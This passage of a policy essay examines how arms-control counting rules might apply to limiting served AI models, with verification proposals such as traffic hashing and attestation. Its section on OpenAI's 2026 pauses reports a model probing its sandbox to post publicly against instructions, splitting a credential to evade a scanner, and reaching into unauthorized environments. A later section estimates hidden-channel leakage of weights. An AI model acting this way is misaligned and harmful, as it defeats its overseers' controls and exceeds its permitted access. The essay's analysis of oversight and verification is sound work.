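A treaty could borrow the lists of sales channels in these laws, but not their tests. Its test would need to be whether the weights are in an accelerator's memory, regardless of who sends the requests or whether anyone pays.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Companies have sometimes stopped serving a model without any law requiring it. The best documented case is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, then paused access after the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

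In one incident, OpenAI was testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the software enclosure meant to block outside access, found one, and posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

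OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one from Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. OpenAI had given nobody outside the company access to its model, but the model's work soon spread to competitors. A definition of deployment based on who has access would not have covered this case.

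In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the credential never passed through the scanner whole. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

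OpenAI used these failures to write new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model connected without good reason to other computing environments belonging to the employee it was working for, and tried but failed to connect to some belonging to other employees. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks. All of this is OpenAI's own account, and no outsider has confirmed when instances stopped or how many there were.

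During the pause, staff could not use the model, but OpenAI still had to run instances of it to retrain it and replay the earlier failures. A limit that counted every loaded instance would have classed the model as served throughout. If the limit exempted testing, the model would have been classed as stored during the pause, though some accelerators were still running it, and as served again afterward. Retraining also changed the weights, so an inspector who identified models by their weights would have recorded that one model was retired and another arrived.

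None of this would have counted as deployment under California's law. The credential incident might have been reportable, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls. But the model's behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes the first judgment on that. Outsiders learned about the pause from a blog post after it ended. By contrast, New START gave a party that took a missile out of its silo five days to notify the other side.

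A second pause, in August, involved Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework. It also says that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then assessed workloads one at a time before allowing them to resume. Some of Astra's training and testing met the new standards, but a significant number of workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

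So for a time OpenAI was running Astra in some places and had stopped it in others, and the model as a whole could not usefully be called stored or served. New START avoided this problem by classifying each missile, rather than each type of missile, as deployed or non-deployed. An AI treaty would likewise have to classify each instance of a model.

### How quickly a stored model becomes a served one

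The time to load a model is the size of its weights divided by the speed at which the accelerators can read them:

loading time = (number of parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ reading speed

A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At an assumed reading speed of 10 gigabytes a second, it loads in 100 seconds. The table shows the loading time under other assumptions.

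| Assumed reading speed | 1 terabyte (one byte per parameter) | 2 terabytes (two bytes per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 10 gigabytes a second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 100 gigabytes a second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |

Loading a thousand instances need not take a thousand times as long as loading one. If each data hall already has a local copy of the weights, the instances can load in parallel. Even if there is only one copy, each instance that finishes loading can pass the weights on to another. At 10 gigabytes a second, the number of instances would double every 100 seconds, reaching 1,024 after ten rounds, or about 17 minutes. At the illustrative ten GPUs each used earlier, they would fill more than 10,000 GPUs.

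In practice, start-up takes longer than this arithmetic suggests, because the operator has to clear other work off the accelerators, start the software that handles requests, and check that the instances answer properly. The most important constraint is having spare accelerators, since an operator with none must stop serving something else. But even if start-up took a whole day, it would be much faster than putting more warheads on American submarines, which would take many months.

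New START's timetables would therefore be too slow for models. At the assumed speed, an operator could load a one-terabyte model more than 4,000 times in the five days the treaty allowed for reporting a moved missile, and 36 times in the hour a host had to freeze a base. Unloading a missile takes a crew and equipment, just as loading does. Hiding a model would be even faster than loading it, because the file on disk has not changed and the operator can clear the model from memory without saving anything.

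It is less clear how much this speed would destabilise a treaty. Uploading warheads takes months, which gave each side time to notice the other doing it and load warheads of its own. If both sides can load models within an hour, a country that discovers a violation can respond within an hour, provided that it has similar models and enough spare accelerators. This would preserve a balance between rivals, but it would increase the danger of accidents and misuse, because more instances would be running. The ability to respond in kind would therefore help a treaty whose purpose was safety much less than it helped New START.

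A treaty could also create a delay by rule, for example by requiring developers to give 30 days' notice before serving any new model. The American state laws create no such delay, since a developer may publish its transparency report when it deploys the model. Under a notice rule, honest developers would wait, and an inspector who found the model running during the 30 days could establish a violation without counting instances. New START's rule on where spare missiles could be kept worked in much the same way. The delay would give no physical protection, though, because a country that decided to leave the treaty could ignore it.

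### Which dangers a limit on serving would reduce

Some dangers grow with the amount of inference, including automated AI research and cyberattacks by large numbers of agents. A cap on running instances would limit these dangers directly, but it would have to include internal use, because automated research happens inside the developer's own data centres. A cap that used California's definition of "deploy" would leave this research out.

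Inspectors also have the best chance of checking activity on this scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied ways to verify rules on uses that involve thousands of AI chips for several months. They chose that scope partly so that verification would not intrude on smaller activities. For uses of that size, they think states could eventually become confident about compliance, although many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested thoroughly.

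Activity below that scale could still be considerable. A stock of 1,000 chips could run 100 instances at ten chips each. Over 60 days of continuous use, they would work a total of 144,000 hours. If an instance did as much in an hour as a person does, this would equal about 72 years of full-time work, though that rate will be too high for some tasks and far too low for others. This much work might be enough to find a serious flaw in widely used software. It would be a small fraction of what a leading developer could do with all its accelerators, so a cap would still limit the largest efforts.

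Other dangers need very little inference. California's list of catastrophic risks includes expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a person might get that help in one long conversation. A cap would mostly drive out harmless use, because someone who wants a weapon will make that request whether or not the service is short of capacity, and will probably pay more for it than people with idle questions. If dangerous requests were instead scattered at random among the others, a cap would reduce the risk in proportion. For example, if each request had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to disaster, 100 million requests would carry a risk of about 10 percent, and halving the requests would roughly halve the risk.

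The same is true of loss of control, as in the incidents at OpenAI. The company had given a limited number of staff access to the model, and the model escaped onto GitHub during a single test, so no plausible limit on the number of instances would have prevented the escape. Testing, monitoring and the ability to stop the model did help.

A model can be stolen even if no instances of it are running. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. A limit on serving might help slightly by reducing the number of data centres that hold a copy of the weights, but the archived file would still exist. California requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's storage as well as its use. Its reporting rule is narrower, since unauthorised access to weights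 counts as a critical safety incident in itself only if it results in death or injury. The earlier New York draft would have required developers to report a theft that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt.

To prevent a single dangerous use, a condition on serving would work better than a cap. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it on a large scale. A model that failed would stay in storage or in limited testing, however few copies the developer wanted to run. Inspectors would need to identify the model behind each running instance and check that it was the same one that had passed the test, whereas enforcing a cap would require them to count the instances.

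## What a limit on served models would count

A treaty that capped served models would need a unit of measurement, and operators would adapt to whichever one the negotiators chose. Negotiators could count distinct models, running instances, the accelerators used for serving, the tokens a model produces, or the computation it uses.

A hypothetical example shows how these units differ. An operator owns 100,000 accelerators in five data centres and uses 40,000 of them to serve one model. Each instance of the model needs 16 accelerators, so the operator runs 2,500 instances. The other 60,000 accelerators train new models, run scientific simulations, or do ordinary computing for cloud customers, who rent them by the hour. Each accelerator is as fast as the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that can perform almost 10^15 operations a second.

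### What each unit would miss and reward

Counting distinct models gives a total of one, which would not change if the operator shut down 2,499 of its instances. This unit suits a treaty that permits only models that have passed a safety test, because inspectors would need a list of models anyway. It would fail as a cap on scale, because it would push operators to serve everyone from a single large model and would penalise a university that hosted thirty small ones. Negotiators would also have to decide whether retraining, such as OpenAI's during its 2026 pause, makes a model a new one.

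Counting instances gives 2,500. This is the nearest equivalent to New START's count of the warheads on each missile, and it follows the amount of work more closely. But instances vary in size far more than reentry vehicles do. If a small model fits on one accelerator, the same 40,000 accelerators could hold 40,000 instances. A cap of 2,500 would block most of those, yet it would allow 2,500 instances of the largest model the operator could build. The operator could also halve its count to 1,250 while doing roughly the same work, by running each instance on 32 accelerators and having it handle more requests at once. New START's one-warhead rule for bombers created the same incentive to put more into each counted unit. The boundary of an instance can also be unclear, because some serving software has one group of accelerators read requests and another write the answers.

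Counting the accelerators used for serving gives 40,000, and a large instance then counts for more than a small one. Chips differ in speed, so the treaty would need a common measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the "H100-equivalent", under which a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Serving also depends on memory, because the whole model has to fit in the accelerators' memory. The draft includes memory as well as speed in its test for which groups of chips need monitoring, though the purpose there is to prevent hidden training. The weakness of this unit is that the count depends on which accelerators are classed as serving. An operator could lower its count by relabelling accelerators as research machines, and staff might use the same instance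 for research in the morning and for customers in the afternoon.

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. If each instance produced 1,000 tokens a second, an assumed figure, the operator would produce 2.5 million a second, or 216 billion a day. Counting tokens measures output directly, whatever hardware produced it. But a token from a weak model counts as much as one from a strong model, and a developer can change how its model divides up text so that each token holds more. Inspectors would have to rely on the operator's own logs, where they would see how much business it does. Idle instances produce no tokens, so the operator could keep any number of them loaded in reserve. New START avoided this problem with bombers by counting them even when they were empty.

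A treaty that counted computation could use the floating-point operation, the same unit as most proposals for limiting training, and would capture the extra work that reasoning systems do before they answer. But the training limits themselves could not carry over. The operator's 40,000 serving accelerators can perform up to 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or 3.4 × 10^24 in a day. The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and this operator would pass that figure every day even if its chips averaged 30 percent of their top speed. Because serving continues indefinitely, unlike a training run, the treaty would have to cap a rate. Capping the highest possible rate would amount to capping accelerators, while capping the rate actually used would ignore idle chips, just as a token cap would ignore idle instances.

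### Why a fixed number would allow more each year

A limit on missiles or warheads means much the same after seven years as it did at the start. A limit on AI hardware would allow more work each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Suppose new software lets the invented operator produce the same output with half the accelerators and half the operations, and the treaty has set each cap at the operator's current level.

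| Unit of the cap | Cap | Work possible after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct models | 1 | As much as its hardware allows |
| Running instances | 2,500 | The same, or twice as much if each instance keeps its 16 accelerators |
| Accelerators used for serving | 40,000 | Twice as much |
| Tokens | 2.5 million a second | The same |
| Computation | 4 × 10^19 operations a second | Twice as much |

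A token cap holds up best here, but it would fail in another way because next year's model may do more with the same number of tokens.

The gains also compound. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The estimate covers training, and serving may improve faster or slower. If serving improved at the same rate, 40,000 accelerators would do as much work after one year as 120,000 do today, and as much as 360,000 after two. To hold the amount of work steady, the treaty would have to lower the cap to about 13,300 accelerators after one year and 4,400 after two. Operators would have to switch off chips they had paid for or use them for something else.

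Negotiators could write such a schedule into the treaty, but they would have to guess the pace of improvement years ahead. They could instead let a joint body revise the number. Under the draft agreement, the head of its technical body could change some thresholds immediately if a delay would create a security risk. After 30 days the change would need the approval of an executive council, on which the United States and China would each have a veto. This works for an emergency but less well for a routine yearly cut, which a country whose engineers were ahead on efficiency could veto.

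The most drastic remedy is to stop the improvements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, would restrict research that improved the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", and the design of more efficient AI chips. This would keep the meaning of a cap roughly constant, but it would also forbid much of the ordinary engineering that makes AI services cheaper. The treaty's purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which can justify broader restrictions than the purpose of a serving limit could.

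### New START's counting rules applied to the operator

For missiles, New START counted the warheads each one carried. Under an equivalent rule, the operator would declare how many instances each data centre was running, and inspectors would check a sample. The total would be 2,500 instances.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead. The equivalent would be to assign a fixed number to each data centre that served a model. If that number were one, the operator's five data centres would give it a total of five. Inspectors would need only a list of sites, and the operator would not have to reveal what happened inside them. But the operator could triple the hardware at every site without changing its total, so the rule would encourage operators to build a few enormous data centres.

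The 800 limit covered launchers whether or not they held missiles. An equivalent limit on served models would count every accelerator, whatever it was doing, for a total of 100,000.

Now suppose the operator takes the other 60,000 accelerators off their present work and loads the same model onto them, without buying any chips or constructing any buildings.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
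| Count the running instances | 2,500 | 6,250 |
| Count each serving data centre as one | 5 | 5 |
| Count every accelerator | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The operator is now running 2.5 times as many instances, but the site count has not changed. The instance count rose only once the new instances were running, and loading the model takes hours at most.

The 800 limit addressed this problem for missiles. On the February 2018 totals, the United States could have enlarged its deployed force by at most 23 percent without building or restoring launchers, and Russia by 48 percent. The invented operator could expand by 150 percent. If a treaty capped only instances, at 2,500, the operator could also legally buy another 100,000 accelerators and leave them idle, which would raise its potential to 12,500 instances. A cap of 100,000 on all accelerators would still let the operator reassign the ones it had,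 but it could never run more than 6,250 instances, and the other side could plan for that number.

### What a cap on every accelerator would cost

New START's limits of 700 and 800 allowed one spare launcher for every seven deployed missiles and bombers. At the same ratio, an operator with 40,000 serving accelerators could own about 45,700 in all. The hypothetical operator, which owns 100,000, would have to give up more than 54,000 and could keep fewer than one in ten of the 60,000 it now uses for other work.

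A country loses little by giving up a silo, which has no use except to launch a missile. The operator's 60,000 other accelerators, by contrast, might include 25,000 that train models, 15,000 that simulate weather and chemical reactions, and 20,000 that cloud customers rent. Some people would welcome the loss of training capacity, but the same accelerators train models that read medical scans and test other models for dangerous behaviour. Losing the simulation capacity would harm scientific work without improving safety. The rented accelerators would be harder to deal with because the operator may not know what its customers are running. Some customers may be serving models themselves, and a treaty would have to decide whose total those instances counted toward.

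With a looser cap, the operator would lose less work but also be less restrained. If the treaty allowed all 100,000 accelerators, the operator would lose no work, but its potential to expand would stay at 2.5 times. Negotiators could not remove this trade-off by choosing a different cap.

A limit on served models could exempt accelerators that operators had locked out of serving, as New START exempted converted bombers. But the available locks mostly restrict training instead. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the institute's treaty, described slowing the connections between groups of chips. A large training run needs the groups to exchange updates constantly, while separate instances of a finished model hardly need to communicate, so slow connections leave a cluster fit for serving but poor at training. A limit on serving would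 need a cluster that can train a model but not run it, which is much harder because running the model is the first half of every training step.

Simulations may be easier to exempt. They usually need numbers with many digits, whereas AI models run well on rounded ones. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let inspectors restrict the numerical precision of chips to tell AI from other work, and a treaty could leave out accelerators restricted to high precision. Scientists who use AI models in their research would not benefit. Each exemption would also raise the question of whether the owner could undo the conversion, which divided the United States and Russia in 2018.

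The same draft would require operators to switch off hardware if inspectors could not be sure what it was doing, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. A treaty should count a switched-off accelerator as New START counts an empty silo, toward the total but not toward the number in use. Switched-off accelerators cannot serve models, but if they did not count toward the total, an operator could build up a large reserve and turn it on the day the operator left the treaty.

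The cap on every accelerator has one large advantage over a cap on instances: inspectors would not have to know what any chip was running. Baker and colleagues write that to check a cap on the total computing power an actor owns, a verifier needs only the actor's declarations and a search for large undeclared clusters. Operators could keep their models, customers and research private. A cap on instances would preserve far more permitted work but would require some way of looking inside the data centre.

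Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI. The Pentagon could decide by itself which missiles to unload, but under a national cap on accelerators the American government would also have to ration them among rival companies, universities and its own agencies. It could sell permits, as some governments do for carbon emissions, but the largest companies could probably outbid everyone else. Weather services and universities would then bear more of the burden than the firms whose models prompted the treaty.

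### What published proposals limit

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set numerical limits, including a ban on training runs above a certain size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has the lowest ceiling, 10^24 operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Building the Pause Button* sets 10^25, and Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* both set 10^27. Only *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit computing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips.

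Aguirre's is the only one of these figures plainly presented as a limit on running AI. In *Keep the Future Human* he argues that a hard cap on training computation, together with a limit on how fast an AI system can run, could probably prevent runaway superintelligence. The speed limit applies to each system, by which he means connected neural networks and other software. The invented operator's 100,000 accelerators reach a combined 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second, just under the limit. If its 2,500 instances work separately, each counts as its own system and runs at less than 1/6,000 of the limit, so the operator could add as many instances as it liked. The limit is aimed at a single very powerful system, and it would not restrain a country that ran a million ordinary ones.

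The draft agreement is stricter about training and has no cap on serving. Besides the ban above 10^24 operations, it requires approval and monitoring of training runs above 10^22 and sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 on post-training, mainly for models built before the agreement. Its drafters counted between 50 and 100 models already above 10^24 in mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so the drafters concluded that nobody could stop people from using these models but governments could prevent heavy modification.

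The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. The drafters chose 16 so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident and so that illegal training on smaller groups would take too long to be useful. The threshold works less well for serving, because 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold one instance of a one-terabyte model. Anyone with that much hardware could run a leading model outside the monitored system. This would not violate the draft's rules, which allow inference on existing models.

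Scher explained why in his August 2025 talk. As far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model, so a treaty could ban large training runs and leave inference alone. If dangerous models already existed, he said, the treaty would have to draw the line somewhere else. The published draft adds that governments would then have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures.

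Scher's assumption is harder to defend now. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure that its unreleased Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Whether this makes the model "dangerous" in Scher's sense is debatable, because he was mainly concerned with a loss of human control. But a model that can find flaws on that scale does harm or good through inference, and a limit on future training would not restrict its use.

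In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart thought direct restrictions on inference might be feasible but very difficult if a model needed a great deal of hardware, for example more than 64 leading chips. If it could run on consumer hardware, they thought governments probably could not control all the necessary machines. They allowed for a middle case, in which consumer machines could run the model but so slowly that restrictions on data-centre chips would still be effective. The invented operator's model needs only 16 accelerators, fewer than in their example of a difficult but possibly feasible case. But their warning is about keeping a particular model from running anywhere, and a cap on a country's total would still work if a few instances escaped the count.

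None of the thresholds in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison limits how many instances a country or company may run, or how much total computation it may use for serving. Baker and colleagues' ownership cap is the closest published idea to New START's limit of 800, but they describe how to check such a cap without proposing a number.

Any particular number for the limit would be hard to justify. New START's limits were mostly meant to maintain a balance between two similar forces, so having equal limits mattered more than the exact figures. A limit meant to prevent accidents or misuse would need some evidence about how much inference is too much. Even for training, where researchers have more to go on, the draft agreement says that nobody knows what scale would produce dangerous abilities, and it describes many of its numbers as guesses.

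### The objection that AI is not a weapon to be counted

Dodge and Hochberg reject such limits, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that treaties can count and cap. In their view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over what goes into it, such as chips, factories, energy and skilled people. The same model could help a lawyer with a brief, a criminal with a phishing campaign and a biologist with a protein in a single day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They add that China would sign a treaty and then ignore it, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access instead. According to a closing note, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the part of the article containing the counting argument, after a conversation with one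 of the authors.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the general-purpose objection among the standard criticisms of the comparison. Critics also point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks.

The objection is right that a cap would restrict useful work. A cap on instances would reduce both legal briefs and phishing campaigns, and a cap on all accelerators would also reduce weather forecasts. New START also ignored purpose when it counted conventional reentry vehicles along with nuclear ones, but this sacrificed little because neither side had many conventional ones. Any cap on serving tight enough to matter would take something useful away from millions of people, and its supporters would have to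 show that the danger justified this.

It is less convincing about whether anyone could count. Dodge and Hochberg write that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". This is true of weights, which are easy to copy, but much less true of accelerators, and the export controls they favour depend on knowing where accelerators go. They acknowledge that the existing controls leak. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking the use of restricted chips through cloud services. If such leaks make a ceiling worthless, they weaken export controls as well. The real difference is that the United States can impose export controls without China's consent. This matters a great deal if China would never agree to limits or would not keep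 to them, and much less if both governments wanted them.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) offer another reply in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a state project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, and that verification has historically worked under those two conditions. This may help a ban on such projects, but it does little for a limit on serving, because the models a country serves are its civilian AI, and an instance doing automated research in a company's data centre may look the same from outside as one answering customers.

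Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not alike, because we can learn from working out why a nuclear rule would fail for AI. On that view, Dodge and Hochberg give a reason to reject some units and caps, but they do not show that every kind of count would fail. Their argument is weakest against a count of accelerators.

### Agreeing on warning instead of a cap

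Governments that could not agree on a numerical limit might still agree to tell each other what they were doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size before it began and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing AI. Daley considers this agreement weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful, because it would make either government less likely to be surprised into a costly emergency response.

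His conditions are that both sides expect development to continue and that neither believes a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly. A leader that thought it was about to gain a decisive advantage would have no reason to give its rival notice. New START was more secure in this respect, because each country already accepted that the other could destroy it.

Daley's agreement covers training, but he warns that training computation will not remain a good thing to monitor, because reasoning models can gain new abilities from inference without another training run. A warning agreement could also cover serving. Each government might declare how many accelerators it has and what share it uses for serving, then give notice before any large shift. The invented operator would report that it uses 40,000 of its 100,000 accelerators for serving, and would have to give notice before moving the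 other 60,000 to serving.

Choosing the wrong unit would do less harm under such an agreement than under a cap. An operator would have less reason to distort its figures, because a higher number would not force it to switch anything off. Efficiency gains would make the reports harder to interpret, but they would not loosen a limit. Training, science and cloud computing could continue.

A notice is useful only if it arrives early enough for the other side to act. Daley makes this point about training, where discovering a forbidden run after the developer has copied the finished model informs the other side but comes too late to warn it. Reassigning accelerators is faster than training, so a dishonest operator could finish before anyone realized that a notice was missing. Buying 100,000 new accelerators and building somewhere to put them takes much longer. Notices of new construction and chip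 deliveries would therefore give more dependable warning than notices about what existing chips were doing.

Warning a rival would also do nothing to prevent accidents and misuse at home. If an operator gave proper notice and then ran 6,250 instances, its rival would know, but the model would still be available to 2.5 times as many agents or customers. New START used both notices and limits. The parties exchanged notices throughout the treaty's working life, and each side could use the limits to judge when a reported change had gone too far.

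Reporting also has drawbacks, which Daley thinks reinforce one another. Data on how a country uses its accelerators can reveal how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis and when its laboratories run their largest experiments. Better analysis of these reports would make cheating easier to detect, but it would also reveal more secrets to the monitoring side. The monitored country would then hand over less, leaving its rival less certain, and opponents of the agreement could demand more access.

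Daley compares this with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The choice of number depended on how much doubt each government would tolerate, which no instrument could settle. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required the inspections. Negotiators who could not agree on access to data centres might similarly limit large training runs, which are easier to see, and leave out how many copies of the finished models anyone ran.

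## Checking what runs in declared data centres

If two governments agreed to cap running instances and let inspectors into each other's declared data centres, the inspectors would need to know whether each site was running the declared model, how many instances were running, and whether the hardware was doing anything else. New START inspectors could answer similar questions at a missile base by reading identifiers, counting reentry vehicles and looking inside an empty launcher. Racks of accelerators look the same whatever they are running, so data centre inspectors would need records, instruments, or information from the people who work there.

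### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues split verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Their report describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence for these jobs, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main strength | Main weakness |
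|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A record of each chip's activity | The fullest view | Both sides must trust the chip's suppliers, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A copy of the data passing between chips | Works with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power draw | Works with existing chips | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers to analyse the readings |
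| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Nearly ready, with precedents | Depends on how many staff know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources | A state can do it alone | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, so using several would guard against the failure of any one. But they expect that cheats could probably get around the first three layers until research advances substantially, while the three that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation.

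Those three are probably weaker for a cap on instances than for a ban on training. A secret training run would occupy many people for months, and one of them might talk. Running 3,000 instances instead of 2,500 might need only a few engineers, so a cap on instances would depend more on the technical methods.

### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre without letting inspectors read it. The design relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits that a formula computes from any piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. If inspectors hold the hash of a message, the operator cannot later pass off a different message as the original.

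Customers' requests usually reach a data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts them. Cankaya and colleagues would put their device just behind the gateway, where all traffic must pass through it. Networks carry data in small packets, each with a header that works like an address label. The device overwrites the parts of the header that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that both sides help to generate. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals as little as possible. It then computes a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.

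The operator would want proof that the device sent nothing else, so the link to the inspectors runs through a passive splitter, an optical part that divides the light in a fibre and gives the operator an identical copy of the signal. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side built.

The operator keeps the full contents of the traffic. Months later, an inspector can pick any hash and require the operator to produce the data behind it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and a model writes one answer of 120 tokens followed by another of 70. The first hash covers the whole of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator sends the two prompts and answers to a secure facility, which recomputes the hash.

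The storage would be large but affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second and send every token in its own packet. In a year, the operator would store about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and the inspectors would store 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data centre. A less wasteful format could cut these volumes by several orders of magnitude.

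Nobody has yet tested the whole device on hardware, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. Its parts exist, and the German stock exchange uses similar network taps to timestamp trades. The design assumes that someone physically monitors the building to stop data leaving by another route.

Recording commits the operator to an account of its traffic that inspectors can test later, but it does not by itself identify the model or the number of instances. It also covers only traffic that crosses the data centre's boundary. If a developer's agents did AI research inside the data centre, their exchanges with one another would never reach the device, and inspectors would have hashes of only the instructions that came in and the results that went out. Cankaya and colleagues plan a separate design for taps on the internal network, which could capture some of this work.

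### Re-running a sample

To check whether the declared model produced an answer, the secure facility can give that model the same prompt again and compare the results. The operator would first deposit a hash of the model's weights, so that the facility could confirm it had loaded the right file. The operator would also have to log the conditions of the original run, including the software version, the other requests the accelerators processed in the same batch, and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices between possible next tokens.

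Two honest runs can still differ because accelerators round their numbers, and adding rounded numbers in a different order changes the last digits, which occasionally changes a token. Inspectors could tolerate small differences or require the facility to recreate the original conditions exactly. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that outputs can match bit for bit when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software meant to give identical outputs whatever else is in the batch.

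Exact matching matters because any tolerance leaves room to hide information in ordinary-looking answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest gap left in their design.

Inspectors would need to re-run very little. By the formula used earlier for missiles, 3,200 randomly chosen hashes would give a 96 percent chance of finding misreporting that affected one record in a thousand. Ten missile inspections would have had about a 1 percent chance of catching misreporting that rare. For the operator invented in the previous section, two or three of its 2,500 instances produce 0.1 percent of the output. At 150 tokens each, the samples total 480,000 tokens, which one GPU could generate in about four minutes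 at the assumed 2,000 tokens a second. In practice the facility would take longer, because it would have to load the model, read each prompt and recreate each batch.

Of the methods that work with existing chips, re-running comes closest to identifying a model. The sample size in the calculation above does not depend on how much traffic there is, which is a large advantage over opening missiles. But the sample comes only from recorded work, so an instance that never sent anything across the boundary could not appear in it, however many hashes the inspectors chose.

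### Asking the chip

Some accelerators can be checked by attestation, a process for verifying which code and model they have loaded. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support "confidential computing", in which a model runs inside an enclave, a protected part of the hardware meant to be closed to the rest of the machine. The hardware computes a hash of what the enclave has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the one for the declared code and model.

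Attestation could identify a model and also count its instances. If every accelerator had to report, inspectors could add up the reports to count all instances, including those that were loaded but idle, which send no traffic and draw little power. A treaty could count any accelerator without a valid report as serving a model.

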